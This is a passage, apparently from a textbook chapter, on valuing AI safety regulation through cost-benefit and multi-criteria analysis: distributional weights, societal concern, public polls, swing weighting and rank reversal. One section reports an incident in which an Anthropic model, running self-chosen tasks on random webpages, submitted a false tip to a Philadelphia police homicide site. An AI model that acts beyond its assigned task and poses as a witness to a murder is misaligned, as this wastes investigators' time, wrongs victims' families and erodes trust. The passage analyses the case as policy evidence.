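A more serious objection is that governments can help poor people more cheaply with taxes and transfers. Under option C, average earners pay $100 to give each person covered something that person values at $60. If the government taxed the same $100 and gave each person covered $70 in cash, they would prefer the cash. Some value is lost because people respond to taxes by working less or hiring accountants, but cash is still better than option C as long as more than 60 cents of each dollar reaches the recipient.

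When income weights use a power of 1.4, any scheme that takes a dollar from an average earner passes the cost-benefit test if it delivers at least 38 cents to someone on half the average income. An analyst who uses these weights should therefore include a cash payment among the options.

But this objection holds only if the cash is actually paid. A regulator deciding on AI rules usually can't change taxes, so if the legislature won't act, the choice is between option C and nothing. The objection then has the same weakness as the Kaldor–Hicks test, which a policy can pass even if nobody receives the compensation. It also assumes that the $60 reflects what a hearing is worth to people, but those who don't expect anyone to listen to them may offer too little.

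Ordinary cost-benefit analysis isn't much help in designing the transfers either, because it counts a dollar moved from one person to another as zero net benefit. Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center want tax and transfer rules exempted from the White House's requirements, according to Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*.

### Unequal error rates

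Income weights can't capture every kind of unfairness. Suppose 100,000 qualified men and 100,000 qualified women apply for jobs, and recruitment software wrongly rejects 2% of the men and 4% of the women. An update changes these rates to 1% and 4.5%:

| | Men wrongly rejected | Women wrongly rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| After the update | 1,000 | 4,500 | 5,500 |

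If each wrongful rejection does the same harm, an analyst will record the update as an improvement, even though women were already treated worse than men and now fare even worse. If the men and women have similar incomes, weighting by income doesn't change this result, whatever power the weights use. The British formula gives a husband and wife the same weight because it uses household income.

Prioritarianism helps only if the women are worse off overall, but the gap in error rates seems unfair even if they aren't. The analyst could instead give women's rejections a separate weight. The update would fail if that weight were more than twice the men's, but the analyst couldn't get the number from any study of income or spending. Many people would also object to a formula that counts the same injury differently by sex, when the complaint was that the software treated the sexes differently.

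Governments mostly keep this kind of fairness out of the total. The 2023 circular suggested breaking down effects by race, sex or disability where relevant, and allowed an agency to choose an option with lower net benefits because it distributed them better. British public bodies have a separate legal duty to consider equality between groups, and the *Green Book* tells officials to show how a proposal affects each group that equality law protects. For recruitment software, officials could report the error rates for men and women next to the monetary result. Someone would still have to decide how large a gap is acceptable, and whether to accept more errors overall to close it.

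## Counting public concern and what a rule expresses

Recruitment software that treats women worse than men may anger people who never apply for a job through it. An analyst who counts only the rejected applicants will miss this reaction. Regulators of railways and nuclear power have long faced public reactions that seem out of proportion to the number of people harmed. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has tried to work out how much weight to give these reactions.

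### Societal risk and societal concern

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sorts concerns about hazards into two groups. *Individual concerns* are about what a hazard could do to a person, their family and the things they value. *Societal concerns* are about threats to society that could also harm the institutions meant to protect people, such as the government of the day. HSE's examples are nuclear power, rail travel and genetically modified organisms.

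*Societal risk* is the part of societal concern that comes from many people dying in a single event. Analysts describe it by how often events kill a given number of people. In the invented decision, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an event that kills a million people, and option B lowers that chance to 1 in 1,250. A thousand separate accidents a year, each killing one person, would cause as many expected deaths as the event without option B, but with almost no societal risk.

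A hazard can also cause concern without killing many people. According to HSE, people are more averse to a hazard if they find it hard to judge intuitively, if it threatens children or other vulnerable groups, or if some people bear more of the danger than others. Each of these descriptions fits various uses of AI, but none fits bungee jumping, since the people at risk choose it for themselves.

HSE adds that a disaster can destroy trust in the company, the regulator and the government, even if the precautions were very good and the chance of failure was remote. It describes the question of how to guard against this as "intensely political".

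### Do people pay more to avoid a feared death?

*Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007) reports the results of three studies that HSE commissioned to find out whether it should spend more on preventing the kinds of death that people dread.

For the first study, researchers from Newcastle ran small focus groups with 78 people in total in four British cities. Participants compared two causes of death at a time. They had to accept a small increase in one of the two risks, such as 10 in 50 million, and then say how large that increase would have to be before they would switch to the other. Fifty million is roughly the population of Great Britain, so an increase of 10 in 50 million means about ten more deaths a year.

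The two increases between which a person is indifferent show how they value the two risks:

value of preventing a death from A ÷ value of preventing a death from B = increase in B ÷ increase in A

Someone who is indifferent between an extra 10 in 50 million chance of dying in a fire and an extra 30 in 50 million chance of dying as a pedestrian puts three times as much value on preventing the death by fire.

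The researchers first labelled the causes with letters, so participants answered knowing only how high each risk was to begin with. Participants then answered again with the causes named, and the researchers attributed the difference to dread. People clearly dreaded murder, drowning, train accidents and fires in public places, but felt little or no dread of pedestrian accidents. Results for hazardous factories and car accidents were mixed.

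However, people also minded an increase in risk less if the risk was low to begin with, and this roughly cancelled out the dread. The Newcastle researchers concluded that HSE should value all these deaths equally, at the £1.38 million the government then used for road deaths.

This conclusion may not carry over to AI, because it depends on the feared risk being low. In the invented decision, each person's risk of dying in the catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 a year, which averages 500 deaths a year in a population of 50 million. Train accidents in Britain kill far fewer people than that. If people dread an AI catastrophe as much as a train crash, the risk may not be low enough to offset the dread.

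The cancelling effect is also a little suspicious. Under the VSL formula, it should hardly matter whether a risk starts at 5 or 50 in 50 million. But one strategy the researchers discussed with participants was to make the two total risks equal. Anyone who did this would add risk to whichever cause started lower, regardless of how they felt about dying that way.

In the second study, a team from three other universities asked people what they wanted the government to prioritise. Participants chose between scenarios that differed in the number of deaths, the victims' ages, how long the victims had been ill and who was to blame. They prioritised victims under 40, deaths that followed years of serious pain, and victims who were not at fault.

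They also seemed to care much more about rail passengers than about people in cars, but the scenarios described the passengers as blameless and the car drivers as responsible for their own deaths. When the researchers used their statistical model to estimate the result for blameless drivers, the premium for rail fell to 16%.

A 16% premium would rarely change a decision about AI. Option B passes without the premium at a VSL of $14.2 million. At the OECD's $8.5 million, the premium would raise the value of each death prevented to $9.86 million, which is still just short of option B's cost of $10 million. Nobody knows whether the premium for AI would be larger or smaller than the one for trains.

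In the third study, Michael Spackman of the consultancy NERA reviewed what economists, philosophers, sociologists and others had written about societal concern. He concluded that cost-benefit analysis can never capture every important consideration, but found no substantial reason to give it a smaller role in decisions about public safety. He also thought analysts could include some concerns in their calculations, such as the wellbeing of children.

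Spackman also distinguished between people's views as users, who mainly want to be safe themselves, and as citizens. A passenger cares little whether they die alone or with 300 others, but a citizen may care a great deal whether the country loses a million people at once. A VSL estimated from wages reflects only the user's view.

### Fear, blame and shame

A standard risk assessment considers how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. In *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Wolff argues that the cause of a harm matters too, because people react differently to bad luck than to negligence. Fear, blame and shame might each give a government a reason to spend more on preventing some deaths than others.

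Fear is the easiest of the three to fit into a cost-benefit analysis, because being afraid is unpleasant and changes what people do. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the following year as a result. A measure that reduces fear can therefore have benefits even if it does little to reduce the danger, but an honest explanation might reduce the fear for much less money.

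Blame depends on what the people in charge knew. In 1999 two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London after one passed a red signal, and 31 people died. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years. The deaths would have been just as bad if nobody could have foreseen them, but people had a further complaint because the railway had been warned.

Shame, the counterpart of blame, falls on those who let the failure happen, and it can be a good reason to spend more than the expected deaths justify. If independent testers tell a government that a model has a dangerous flaw, and the government allows its release anyway, officials will have done wrong as well as harm. They have reason to avoid that wrong, just as a person has more reason to avoid killing someone through negligence than through pure accident.

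But officials may also spend public money just to avoid criticism. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the spending would still be worthwhile if nobody could trace the failure back to them. Fixing a signal that drivers keep missing would still be worthwhile, but an expensive review of a minor risk that is in the newspapers probably wouldn't.

A regulator's reputation does matter to the public in one respect, because people who no longer trust the regulator may ignore its warnings. An analyst should then count the harm from ignored warnings, but not the regulator's embarrassment.

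Trying to avoid blame can even make people less safe. Under option B, the government requires tests, and if a model that passed them kills people, the public will blame the government for approving it. A minister who cared only about avoiding blame might therefore prefer to do nothing, although that would mean 200 more expected deaths a year.

### What a law expresses

Some people support a right to human review because they think a decent society gives people a hearing, even if the hearing doesn't change the result. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offers a theory of why this might matter in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She argues that people value things in different ways, not just to different degrees. For example, they love their children, respect their colleagues and use their tools. In her view, acting rationally partly means expressing the right attitude toward what one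 values, and putting a price on something expresses the attitude suited to things people use.

Sending a grieving friend $50 instead of coming to the funeral is the wrong response, even if the friend would have paid less than $50 to have the sender there. Similarly, a government that gave people $70 in cash instead of a hearing might leave them better off in their own judgment but fail to treat them with respect.

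Anderson also objects to using wages to work out what people's lives are worth. A parent may take a dangerous job for the extra pay out of a duty to support their children. That pay is then a poor measure of how much the parent values their own safety, and an even worse guide to how much danger a government should let others impose on them.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996) that laws can state what a community is committed to as well as control what people do. For example, most countries forbid people to sell their votes, and few citizens would want that ban to depend on a yearly cost-benefit analysis. Supporters of option C could likewise argue that the right to have a human reconsider a decision is a standing commitment, which shouldn't be overturned because respondents to one survey offered to pay little for it on average.

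One objection is that making a statement has no value unless it has effects. Adler, the legal scholar who defends prioritarianism, argues in *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000) that a law's meaning is not in itself a moral reason for or against it. If the government passed option C and every landlord and lender ignored it, the law would still express a worthy commitment, but it is hard to see what good that would do.

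One harder case for Adler is Alabama's ban on interracial marriage, which voters removed from the state constitution in 2000. The US Supreme Court had made such bans unenforceable in 1967, so the repeal changed nobody's legal rights, but it still seems to have been worth doing. Adler could reply that the ban insulted people and might have encouraged others to discriminate, and that these are effects. That reply works fairly well, but it also means an analyst who leaves out what a law expresses may be leaving out real effects.

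Sunstein himself focuses largely on consequences. He is mainly interested in how legal statements change social norms, and he doesn't think a good message can justify a law that does harm. Researchers can look for such changes. If option C made a hearing seem normal, for instance, companies might start offering reviews that the law doesn't require.

Expressive value doesn't justify unlimited costs either. If the people covered by option C would each pay $60 for a right that costs $100 per person, the shortfall is $1.2 billion a year. Anyone who argues that expressive value makes up the difference should explain why it is worth that much, and why a cheaper law couldn't express the same thing. A right to review limited to decisions about housing, jobs and benefits might express almost the same respect.

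Another objection is that public concern may rest on a mistake. In 1995 Shell planned to sink an old oil platform, the Brent Spar, in the Atlantic. Greenpeace campaigned against the plan and later apologised for greatly overestimating how much oil was left on board. A government shouldn't pay to prevent a harm that people only imagine, unless their fear is itself harmful and nobody can correct it.

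But the right figure wouldn't have satisfied everyone, because some people objected to using the ocean as a dump at all. HSE mentions the Brent Spar as a case where people rejected a risk assessment because they didn't share the value judgements behind it. An analyst should correct the mistake about the oil without treating the objection to dumping as a mistake.

It is also harder to say what mistake the public would be making about AI. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed also saw a serious chance of catastrophe, so someone who fears AI may be wrong but is hardly ignoring the experts.

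### A false tip about a murder

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The model filled in a form, indicating that it might have information about one of the cases. The website marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it.

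Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). It told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the event. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". They said that their own safeguards had limited the impact, but that it was no less serious for an AI system to pose as someone with knowledge of a homicide.

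Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described this and similar cases as having had "minimal real-world impact". That is right if impact means measurable damage. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials met with Anthropic's representatives afterwards. If the police spent 100 hours on the whole affair at $60 an hour, it cost them $6,000. A sizeable safety measure could not pass a cost-benefit test by preventing a loss that small.

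An analyst should record more than the $6,000, but not all of it as public concern:

| What happened | What to record |
|---|---|
| Police traced the tip and met with Anthropic | The cost of their time, in dollars |
| Another false tip might get past the spam filter | The expected cost of wasted investigations, in dollars |
| Anthropic took 72 days to notice | Evidence about how likely more serious harm is |
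| A model posed as someone with knowledge of a real murder | A wrong to the police and the victim's family, in words |
| People may trust the website or AI companies less | Any change in what people do, such as sending fewer tips |

The third row is probably the most important, because a company that needs ten weeks to notice a false form might need as long to notice something dangerous. The incident is therefore a reason to raise the estimated risk from models that act on the open internet, and with it the value of measures that reduce this risk.

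Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days. A law requiring developers to report incidents promptly after discovering them could have removed only the last nine. Developers would have to monitor their models better to shorten the first 72.

The fourth row has no obvious price. An analyst could ask people what they would pay to stop AI models from impersonating witnesses, but their answers would do little to explain why the impersonation was wrong. The police explained it better when they pointed out that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators". A minister would learn more from a statement like that alongside the $6,000 than from a larger dollar figure.

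### What the public prefers

One police department's anger doesn't show what the public thinks. The broadest evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, who surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. They used a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random, which lets researchers work out how much each feature affects the choice.

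Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in three ways:

| Feature | First version | Second version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect people from harm | Promote innovation | Protection ahead by 12 percentage points |
| Who writes the rules | Governments | Technology firms | Governments ahead by about 3 points |
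| Level | International | National | International ahead by about 3 points |

A gap of 12 points means that people chose a proposal about 56% of the time if its purpose was safety and 44% if it was innovation. These figures slightly understate the preference because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs. This implies that people chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time when the purposes differed.

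The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, and weaker in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance. People with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than people with none of these. This matters for multi-criteria analysis because the experts and officials who usually set the weights tend to belong to the first group.

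American voters look more united in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the report on the poll of 1,007 likely voters mentioned earlier. The advocacy group wrote the questions itself and ran the poll on June 10 and 11, 2026, with people who had signed up for online panels. Most questions made respondents choose between two policies:

| Choice | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
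|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 13% |

The institute paired each policy with the strongest objection to it, which is better than asking whether people like safety. The results still depend heavily on the alternatives offered. Support for banning data centers from the respondent's area was 57% when the only other choice was data centers without AI rules, but 38% when the other choice was data centers with safety rules.

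Wording also made a difference. Mandatory safety testing before release, which is close to option B, had 71% support, while federal national-security testing had 59%. In 2023 the pollster YouGov repeated some of the institute's earlier questions and got similar answers. This is reassuring about the panel, but YouGov used the same wording, so its results can't show whether the questions were slanted.

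### Why support is not willingness to pay

Suppose 71% of the 100 million people in the invented country support option B, whose testing costs $2 billion a year. If each supporter would pay $10 a year and everyone else nothing, the total is $0.71 billion and the option fails a cost-benefit test. If each supporter would pay $50, the total is $3.55 billion and the option passes, although a poll would show 71% support in both cases.

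People who support a rule may expect somebody else to pay for it. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 86% of respondents agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, but the question didn't include a cost. Others may be answering as citizens, who can think the government has a duty to test AI models without knowing what the tests are worth to them, just as they can support fair trials without putting a value on them.

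Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment couldn't produce a dollar figure either, because none of the features was a cost. Adding one would be simple. If a safety purpose raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, and each extra $100 a year in tax lowered it by 24, people would be willing to pay about $50 a year for the safety purpose. The answers would still have the usual problems of surveys about hypothetical payments, and the survey would have to define "safety" as a specific reduction in risk.

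Polls are more useful for judging whether a rule will last. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that people are more likely to trust and comply with rules that match their preferences. Their experiment doesn't test this claim, but it seems plausible. If so, public support makes a measure more effective, and an analyst can include that effect when estimating how much the measure reduces risk.

### Counting each concern once

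Much public concern is fear of the same deaths the analyst has already priced. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as risky have a stronger preference for safety. Adding that preference to the value of the deaths prevented would count at least some of the danger twice.

To avoid this, an analyst can imagine that everyone accepts the figures for deaths, injuries and financial losses, and knows that the analysis already covers fairness and agency. Any objection that would disappear is already in the analysis or rests on a mistake. An objection that would remain is a separate concern:

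| Objection | Would it remain? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| "AI could kill me" | No | Value of deaths prevented |
| "I would rather die in a car crash than in an AI attack" | Yes | A premium on the VSL, if surveys support one |
| "Companies get the profits and we get the danger" | No | Distribution of gains and losses |
| "A computer turned me down and nobody will listen" | No | Agency |
| "They knew about the flaw and released it anyway" | Yes | A separate entry, in words |
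| "I read that AI has already killed thousands of people" | No, if the report is false | Nowhere, but the government should correct it |

Researchers can run part of this test as an experiment. The Newcastle team did so by describing the same risks with and without their causes. A similar study could ask people whether they would rather fund a measure that prevents deaths from AI or one that prevents the same number of deaths from road accidents.

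Counting people's own safety twice can nearly double the estimated benefit. Suppose a survey finds that people would pay an average of $30 a year for option B, or $3 billion across 100 million people. At a VSL of $14.2 million, the reduction in each person's own risk is worth $28.40, or $2.84 billion in total. An analyst who adds the two figures will report a benefit of $5.84 billion. But if the $30 includes what people would pay for their own safety, at most $1.60 of it is left for everything else. That is at most $160 million a year in total, and even this could be survey error.

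## Scoring and weighting several criteria

An analyst who has counted deaths, agency and public concern once each still has to choose between options B and C. In multi-criteria decision analysis, the analyst compares the options by scoring and weighting the criteria instead of pricing them. The weights usually imply prices anyway, though the people who set them may not notice.

### Choosing the criteria

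Suppose a panel compares options A, B and C on four criteria: lives, cost, agency and public concern. To keep the tables small, it leaves out the option of doing nothing.

The criteria shouldn't overlap. For instance, if panel members give option C a high score for concern because people like the right to human review, they are counting agency twice.

Criteria can also depend on each other without overlapping. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written mainly for British officials, explains that adding up scores is valid only if the trade-off between any two criteria doesn't depend on a third. If a panel member won't state a preference because "it depends", this condition may not hold. For example, someone might say that human review is worth its cost only if the public distrusts the software. The panel should then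 redefine the agency and concern criteria, or merge them.

### Scoring each option from 0 to 100

On each criterion, the best option scores 100 and the worst scores 0. The rest fall in between:

score = 100 × (option's result − worst result) ÷ (best result − worst result)

Option B costs $2 billion a year, on a scale where the worst cost is $5 billion and the best is $0.2 billion. B therefore scores 100 × (2 − 5) ÷ (0.2 − 5) = 62.5 for cost.

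| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Cost | 100 | 62.5 | 0 |
| Agency | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Public concern | 0 | 60 | 100 |

A score of 0 means worst on the list, not worthless. Option A prevents 20 deaths a year and still scores 0 for lives.

Concern has no natural unit, so the panel has to rate it directly. The scores here are invented. The Government Analysis Function accepts direct rating for quick exercises but warns that it mixes up how well an option performs with how much the panel values that performance. For lives and cost, these judgements can be kept separate, with experts estimating the results and the panel deciding what they are worth.

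The formula assumes that each extra billion dollars is equally bad. The panel can check this by naming the cost that seems halfway in badness between $0.2 billion and $5 billion. If the answer is $2.6 billion, a straight line is fine, but scores often don't follow one. In the Government Analysis Function's example, a call centre gains about 50 points by going from 80 to 100 calls an hour, but only about 10 by going from 180 to 200.

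### Weighting the swings

A swing weight depends on how much the options differ on a criterion as well as on how much people care about it. The British government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) gives the example of buying a family car. Safety is very important, but if all the cars are about equally safe, it should get little weight because it doesn't help the buyer choose. A facilitator who asks which criterion matters most is therefore asking the wrong question, and nearly everyone will answer that lives do.

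To find the swing weights, the facilitator describes an imaginary option that is the worst on every criterion. It prevents only 20 deaths, costs $5 billion, gives nobody a right to review and does no more about public concern than option A. Panel members choose the one criterion they would most want to move from worst to best. That swing gets 100 points, and they rate the others against it. The Government Analysis Function suggests asking people to rank the swings before putting numbers on them, because rankings are much more repeatable.

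Suppose the government runs this exercise twice, with a panel from consumer groups and a panel from the finance ministry. Each panel's ratings add up to 250, so dividing them by 2.5 gives weights that add up to 100:

| Swing from worst to best | Consumer panel: rating | Consumer panel: weight | Ministry panel: rating | Ministry panel: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives: from 20 to 200 deaths prevented | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
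| Cost: from $5 billion to $0.2 billion | 75 | 30 | 100 | 40 |
| Agency: from nobody to 30 million people with a right to review | 50 | 20 | 30 | 12 |
| Public concern: from option A's level to option C's | 25 | 10 | 20 | 8 |

People find weights hard to judge. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) built a tool that scores AI bills on five goals, including safety and civil rights. Within the safety score, testing has a weight of 25% and whistleblower protection 10%. In interviews with 24 experts, they heard that the weights felt too abstract to criticise as numbers. This may be partly because a weight for "testing" has no definite meaning until somebody describes the worst and best cases. The tool measures how strongly a bill's text addresses each goal, not whether the bill would work.

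Someone also has to decide who sits on the panel. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009) lists groups whose views the weights might reflect: experts, ministers, officials, the public and the people directly affected. It somewhat favours the informed preferences of people as a whole, but its main advice is that analysts should be open about the choice.

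### Adding up and testing the result

With *v* for a score and *w* for a weight, expressed as a share of 1, an option's total is

V = (w₁ × v₁) + (w₂ × v₂) + (w₃ × v₃) + (w₄ × v₄)

For the consumer panel, option B's total is 0.4 × 100 + 0.3 × 62.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 60 = 64.75.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer panel | 30 | 64.75 | 70 | C |
| Ministry panel | 40 | 69.8 | 60 | B |

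The panels agree about lives, but a disagreement there wouldn't affect the choice between B and C, because both options score 100 on lives. The choice depends on whether C's advantages on agency and concern outweigh B's lower cost. For the consumer panel, C's advantages are worth 20 + 4 = 24 points, compared with 18.75 for B's lower cost. For the ministry, they are worth 15.2 points, compared with 25.

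To test the consumer panel's result, the analyst can change the weight on cost and keep the other three weights in proportion. Option C wins if cost has a weight below about 35, B wins between 35 and 64, and A wins above that. The panel chose 30, so a small increase would make B win.

The analyst should also test the scores. If C's entire lead over B on public concern comes from people liking the right to review, which the panel has already counted under agency, C's overall lead falls from 5.25 points to 1.25. In an example in the British guide on options appraisal, new weights move an option from second place to first. But an earlier table in the guide scores that option 40 on one criterion instead of 80, and with 40 it would stay second.

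### The prices inside the weights

The panels' weights imply a price for preventing a death, although the panels never set one. For the consumer panel, 30 points cover the $4.8 billion range of costs, so one point is worth $0.16 billion. Preventing 180 more deaths is worth 40 points, or $6.4 billion, which is $35.6 million per death. The right to review is worth 20 points, or $3.2 billion, which is $107 for each of 30 million people.

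| What the weights imply | Consumer panel | Ministry panel |
|---|---|---|
| One point | $0.16 billion | $0.12 billion |
| Preventing one death | $35.6 million | $26.7 million |
| Right to review, per person per year | $107 | $48 |
| Full swing in public concern, per year | $1.6 billion | $0.96 billion |

Even the finance ministry values a death prevented at nearly twice the $14.2 million that the US transport department uses. Its officials probably gave lives a large round weight because lives are important, though they may think an AI catastrophe is that much worse than road accidents. If the consumer panel valued a death prevented at $14.2 million, its weight for lives would be 16 points instead of 40 for every 30 points on cost.

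This wouldn't change the consumer panel's choice of option C, but it could change other choices. A panel that meant its weights literally would also approve tests costing $30 million per death prevented. The facilitator should therefore show panel members the implied prices and let them revise their ratings.

The Government Analysis Function's neater solution is to keep cost out of the weights. The consumer panel would then score only the benefits, and with lives, agency and concern still weighted 40:20:10, option A would get 0, B 65.7 and C 100. Moving from B to C adds 34.3 points of benefit for $3 billion, or $87.5 million a point, and the panel has to decide openly whether that is worth paying. It shouldn't divide each option's total by its cost, because the zero on the benefit scale is arbitrary. Option A would then appear to provide no value for money, even though it prevents deaths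 at the same average cost as option B.

### Why weights must follow the range of scores

Suppose option A drops out because developers refuse to publish safety reports and a court backs them. B and C are unchanged, but cost now ranges from $2 billion to $5 billion, so B's score for cost rises from 62.5 to 100. Its score for concern falls from 60 to 0 because it is now the worse of the two. Both options still get full marks for lives. If the consumer panel keeps its old weights, B gets 40 + 30 = 70 and C gets 40 + 20 + 10 = 70, so C loses its lead and the two options tie.

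The tie is a mistake. The 30 points for cost used to cover $4.8 billion and now cover $3 billion, so a point is now worth $0.10 billion. This has lowered the value of the right to review from $107 a person to $67, though nobody decided to change it. To keep the original prices, the panel should cut the weight on cost to 18.75 and the weight on concern to 4, leave agency at 20, and give lives no weight, since the two options no longer differ on that criterion. C then leads by 5.25 points, as before.

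*Rank reversal* is a change in the order of options caused by adding or removing another option, and people can exploit it. Suppose a supporter of option C adds an option D that achieves exactly what C does but costs $20 billion. Nobody would choose D, but it stretches the cost scale so far that the $3 billion difference between B and C looks small. If the ministry panel keeps its old weights, B now scores 81.2 and C scores 90.3, so the ministry switches to C.

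The same error can hide the fact that a safety measure works less well than expected. Suppose independent testing turns out to prevent 50 deaths a year instead of 200, while option A still prevents 20. Options B and C are still the best on lives and keep their scores of 100, while A is still the worst and keeps its 0. With unchanged weights, the ministry would still choose B by a wide margin. But the swing has shrunk from 180 deaths to 30, so the weight for lives should fall from 40 to 6.7. Option A then wins with 40 points to B's 36.5. Since nobody knows how effective AI safety testing is, the most important check in the procedure is probably whether the weights still match the swings.

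One remedy is to repeat the weighting whenever the options or the estimates change. Another is to fix the ends of each scale in advance, for example at 0 and 1,000 deaths prevented, and weight the swing between them. Removing an option then doesn't change the scores of the others.

### Methods that limit trade-offs

In a weighted sum, a high enough score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. Anyone who thinks no saving could justify denying people a hearing will want a different method.

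The simplest method is to set *minimum levels* and discard any option that misses one before scoring the rest. If at least 20 million people must have a right to review, only option C survives. If the cost may not exceed $3 billion, C is discarded. In both cases the minimums determine the result and the weights are never used, so whoever sets the minimums makes the decision. A near miss also counts as a complete failure, so an option that covered 19.9 million people would be discarded however cheap it was.

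A *lexical order* ranks the criteria by importance and uses each one only to break ties on those above it. If lives rank first, A is eliminated and B and C tie. C then wins if agency ranks second, and B wins if cost does. But putting lives first would rank an option that prevented 201 deaths for $100 billion above one that prevented 200 for $2 billion, which hardly anyone would accept.

*Outranking methods* are more subtle. In a simple version of ELECTRE, which the French researcher Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s, one option outranks another if it passes two tests:

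- It is at least as good on criteria that together carry enough of the weight, say 65%.
- It isn't so much worse on any single criterion that the difference amounts to a veto.

With the consumer panel's weights, B is at least as good as C on lives and cost, which carry 40 + 30 = 70% of the weight. C is at least as good as B on lives, agency and concern, which also carry 70%. Each passes the first test against the other, so without a veto they rank equally, and both outrank A.

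Suppose the panel adds a veto, so that no option can outrank one that costs at least $2.5 billion less. C can no longer outrank B, and B wins. If the veto applies to agency instead, so that no option can outrank one that gives 20 million more people a right to review, C wins. With ELECTRE, the panel doesn't have to set a price per person, but it still has to decide how large a loss is too large, and in this example that decision determines which option wins.

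Outranking also discards information. Without the veto, the comparison comes out the same whether C costs $3 billion or $30 billion more than B. The Government Analysis Function points out that because these methods produce only a ranking, they can't show whether the best option is worth its cost.

### What Arrow's theorem implies

Ranking the options on each criterion and combining the rankings would be more convenient than using scores and weights, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that there is no perfect way to do this.

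Arrow showed that when voters rank three or more options, no rule that turns every possible set of their rankings into a consistent overall ranking can meet three modest conditions. If every voter prefers one option to another, the overall ranking must agree. The order of two options must depend only on how voters rank those two. And no single voter may always get their way. Munda, drawing on later work by Arrow and Raynaud, notes that the theorem also applies to criteria that only rank the options, because they play the same role as voters.

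Majority voting across criteria can fail to produce a clear winner. Suppose three safety measures rank in the order X, Y, Z on lives, Y, Z, X on cost, and Z, X, Y on agency. X beats Y on lives and agency, Y beats Z on lives and cost, and Z beats X on cost and agency, so the winner depends on which pair the panel compares first. Unequal weights may not fix this. With weights of 40, 30 and 30 the cycle remains, and if one criterion has more than half the weight, it decides every comparison alone.

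The theorem doesn't apply to a weighted sum, because a weighted sum uses more than rankings. It also uses how far apart the options are and how much a step on one criterion is worth in steps on another. Many people turn to multi-criteria methods to avoid stating exactly these trade-offs. A panel that refuses to state them can still get a ranking, but has to accept that the method will sometimes put A above B, B above C and C above A, or reverse the order of two options when an irrelevant third is removed.

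The theorem doesn't mean that every method is arbitrary. Munda concludes that analysts should look for reasonable rules and be open about their properties. He favours rules based on pairwise majorities, because they rarely reverse a ranking and let weights express importance instead of rates of exchange. He admits that these rules often produce circles, which analysts usually break with rules of thumb.

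### Munda's case for several criteria

Munda argues for multi-criteria evaluation on the grounds that no single scale captures everything that matters about a decision. A city can have a good average income, poor social inclusion and a beautiful skyline, and an overall verdict of "good" would lose most of that. A table of results in their original units shows what an option is bad at as well as what it is good at.

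He also thinks efficiency matters little unless a policy achieves its goal. If Venice charged visitors for entry to reduce crowding, he expects that people would pay and keep coming, so the city would raise money but stay crowded. He would rather set a limit on visitors and then look for the cheapest way of keeping to it. This is a weaker objection to economists' approach than he suggests, since a high enough fee would thin the crowds. But an AI regulator could easily make the same mistake, for instance by setting the fine for developers who skip tests below the cost of the tests.

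Much of his case concerns the process. Following Roy, he doubts that there is a correct answer for the analyst to find, since the people involved partly create the answer by working out what they want. He would have them help draw up the options and criteria, and would add a separate table of how each option affects each group. For option C, tenants and benefit claimants might suggest limiting human review to housing and benefits, which could be much cheaper. An analyst who starts with three fixed options and asks only for weights would miss that suggestion.

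This is the most persuasive part of the argument. His view that weights should express only importance is harder to accept when the decision is about money. If a panel says agency is half as important as lives, a minister still doesn't know whether the right to review is worth $3 billion.

Munda sees cost-benefit analysis and multi-criteria valuation as rivals only if money can correctly express every consequence and efficiency is the sole aim. Otherwise, he would include the cost-benefit result as one criterion among several. This works as long as lives aren't also a separate criterion, since the cost-benefit result already includes them.

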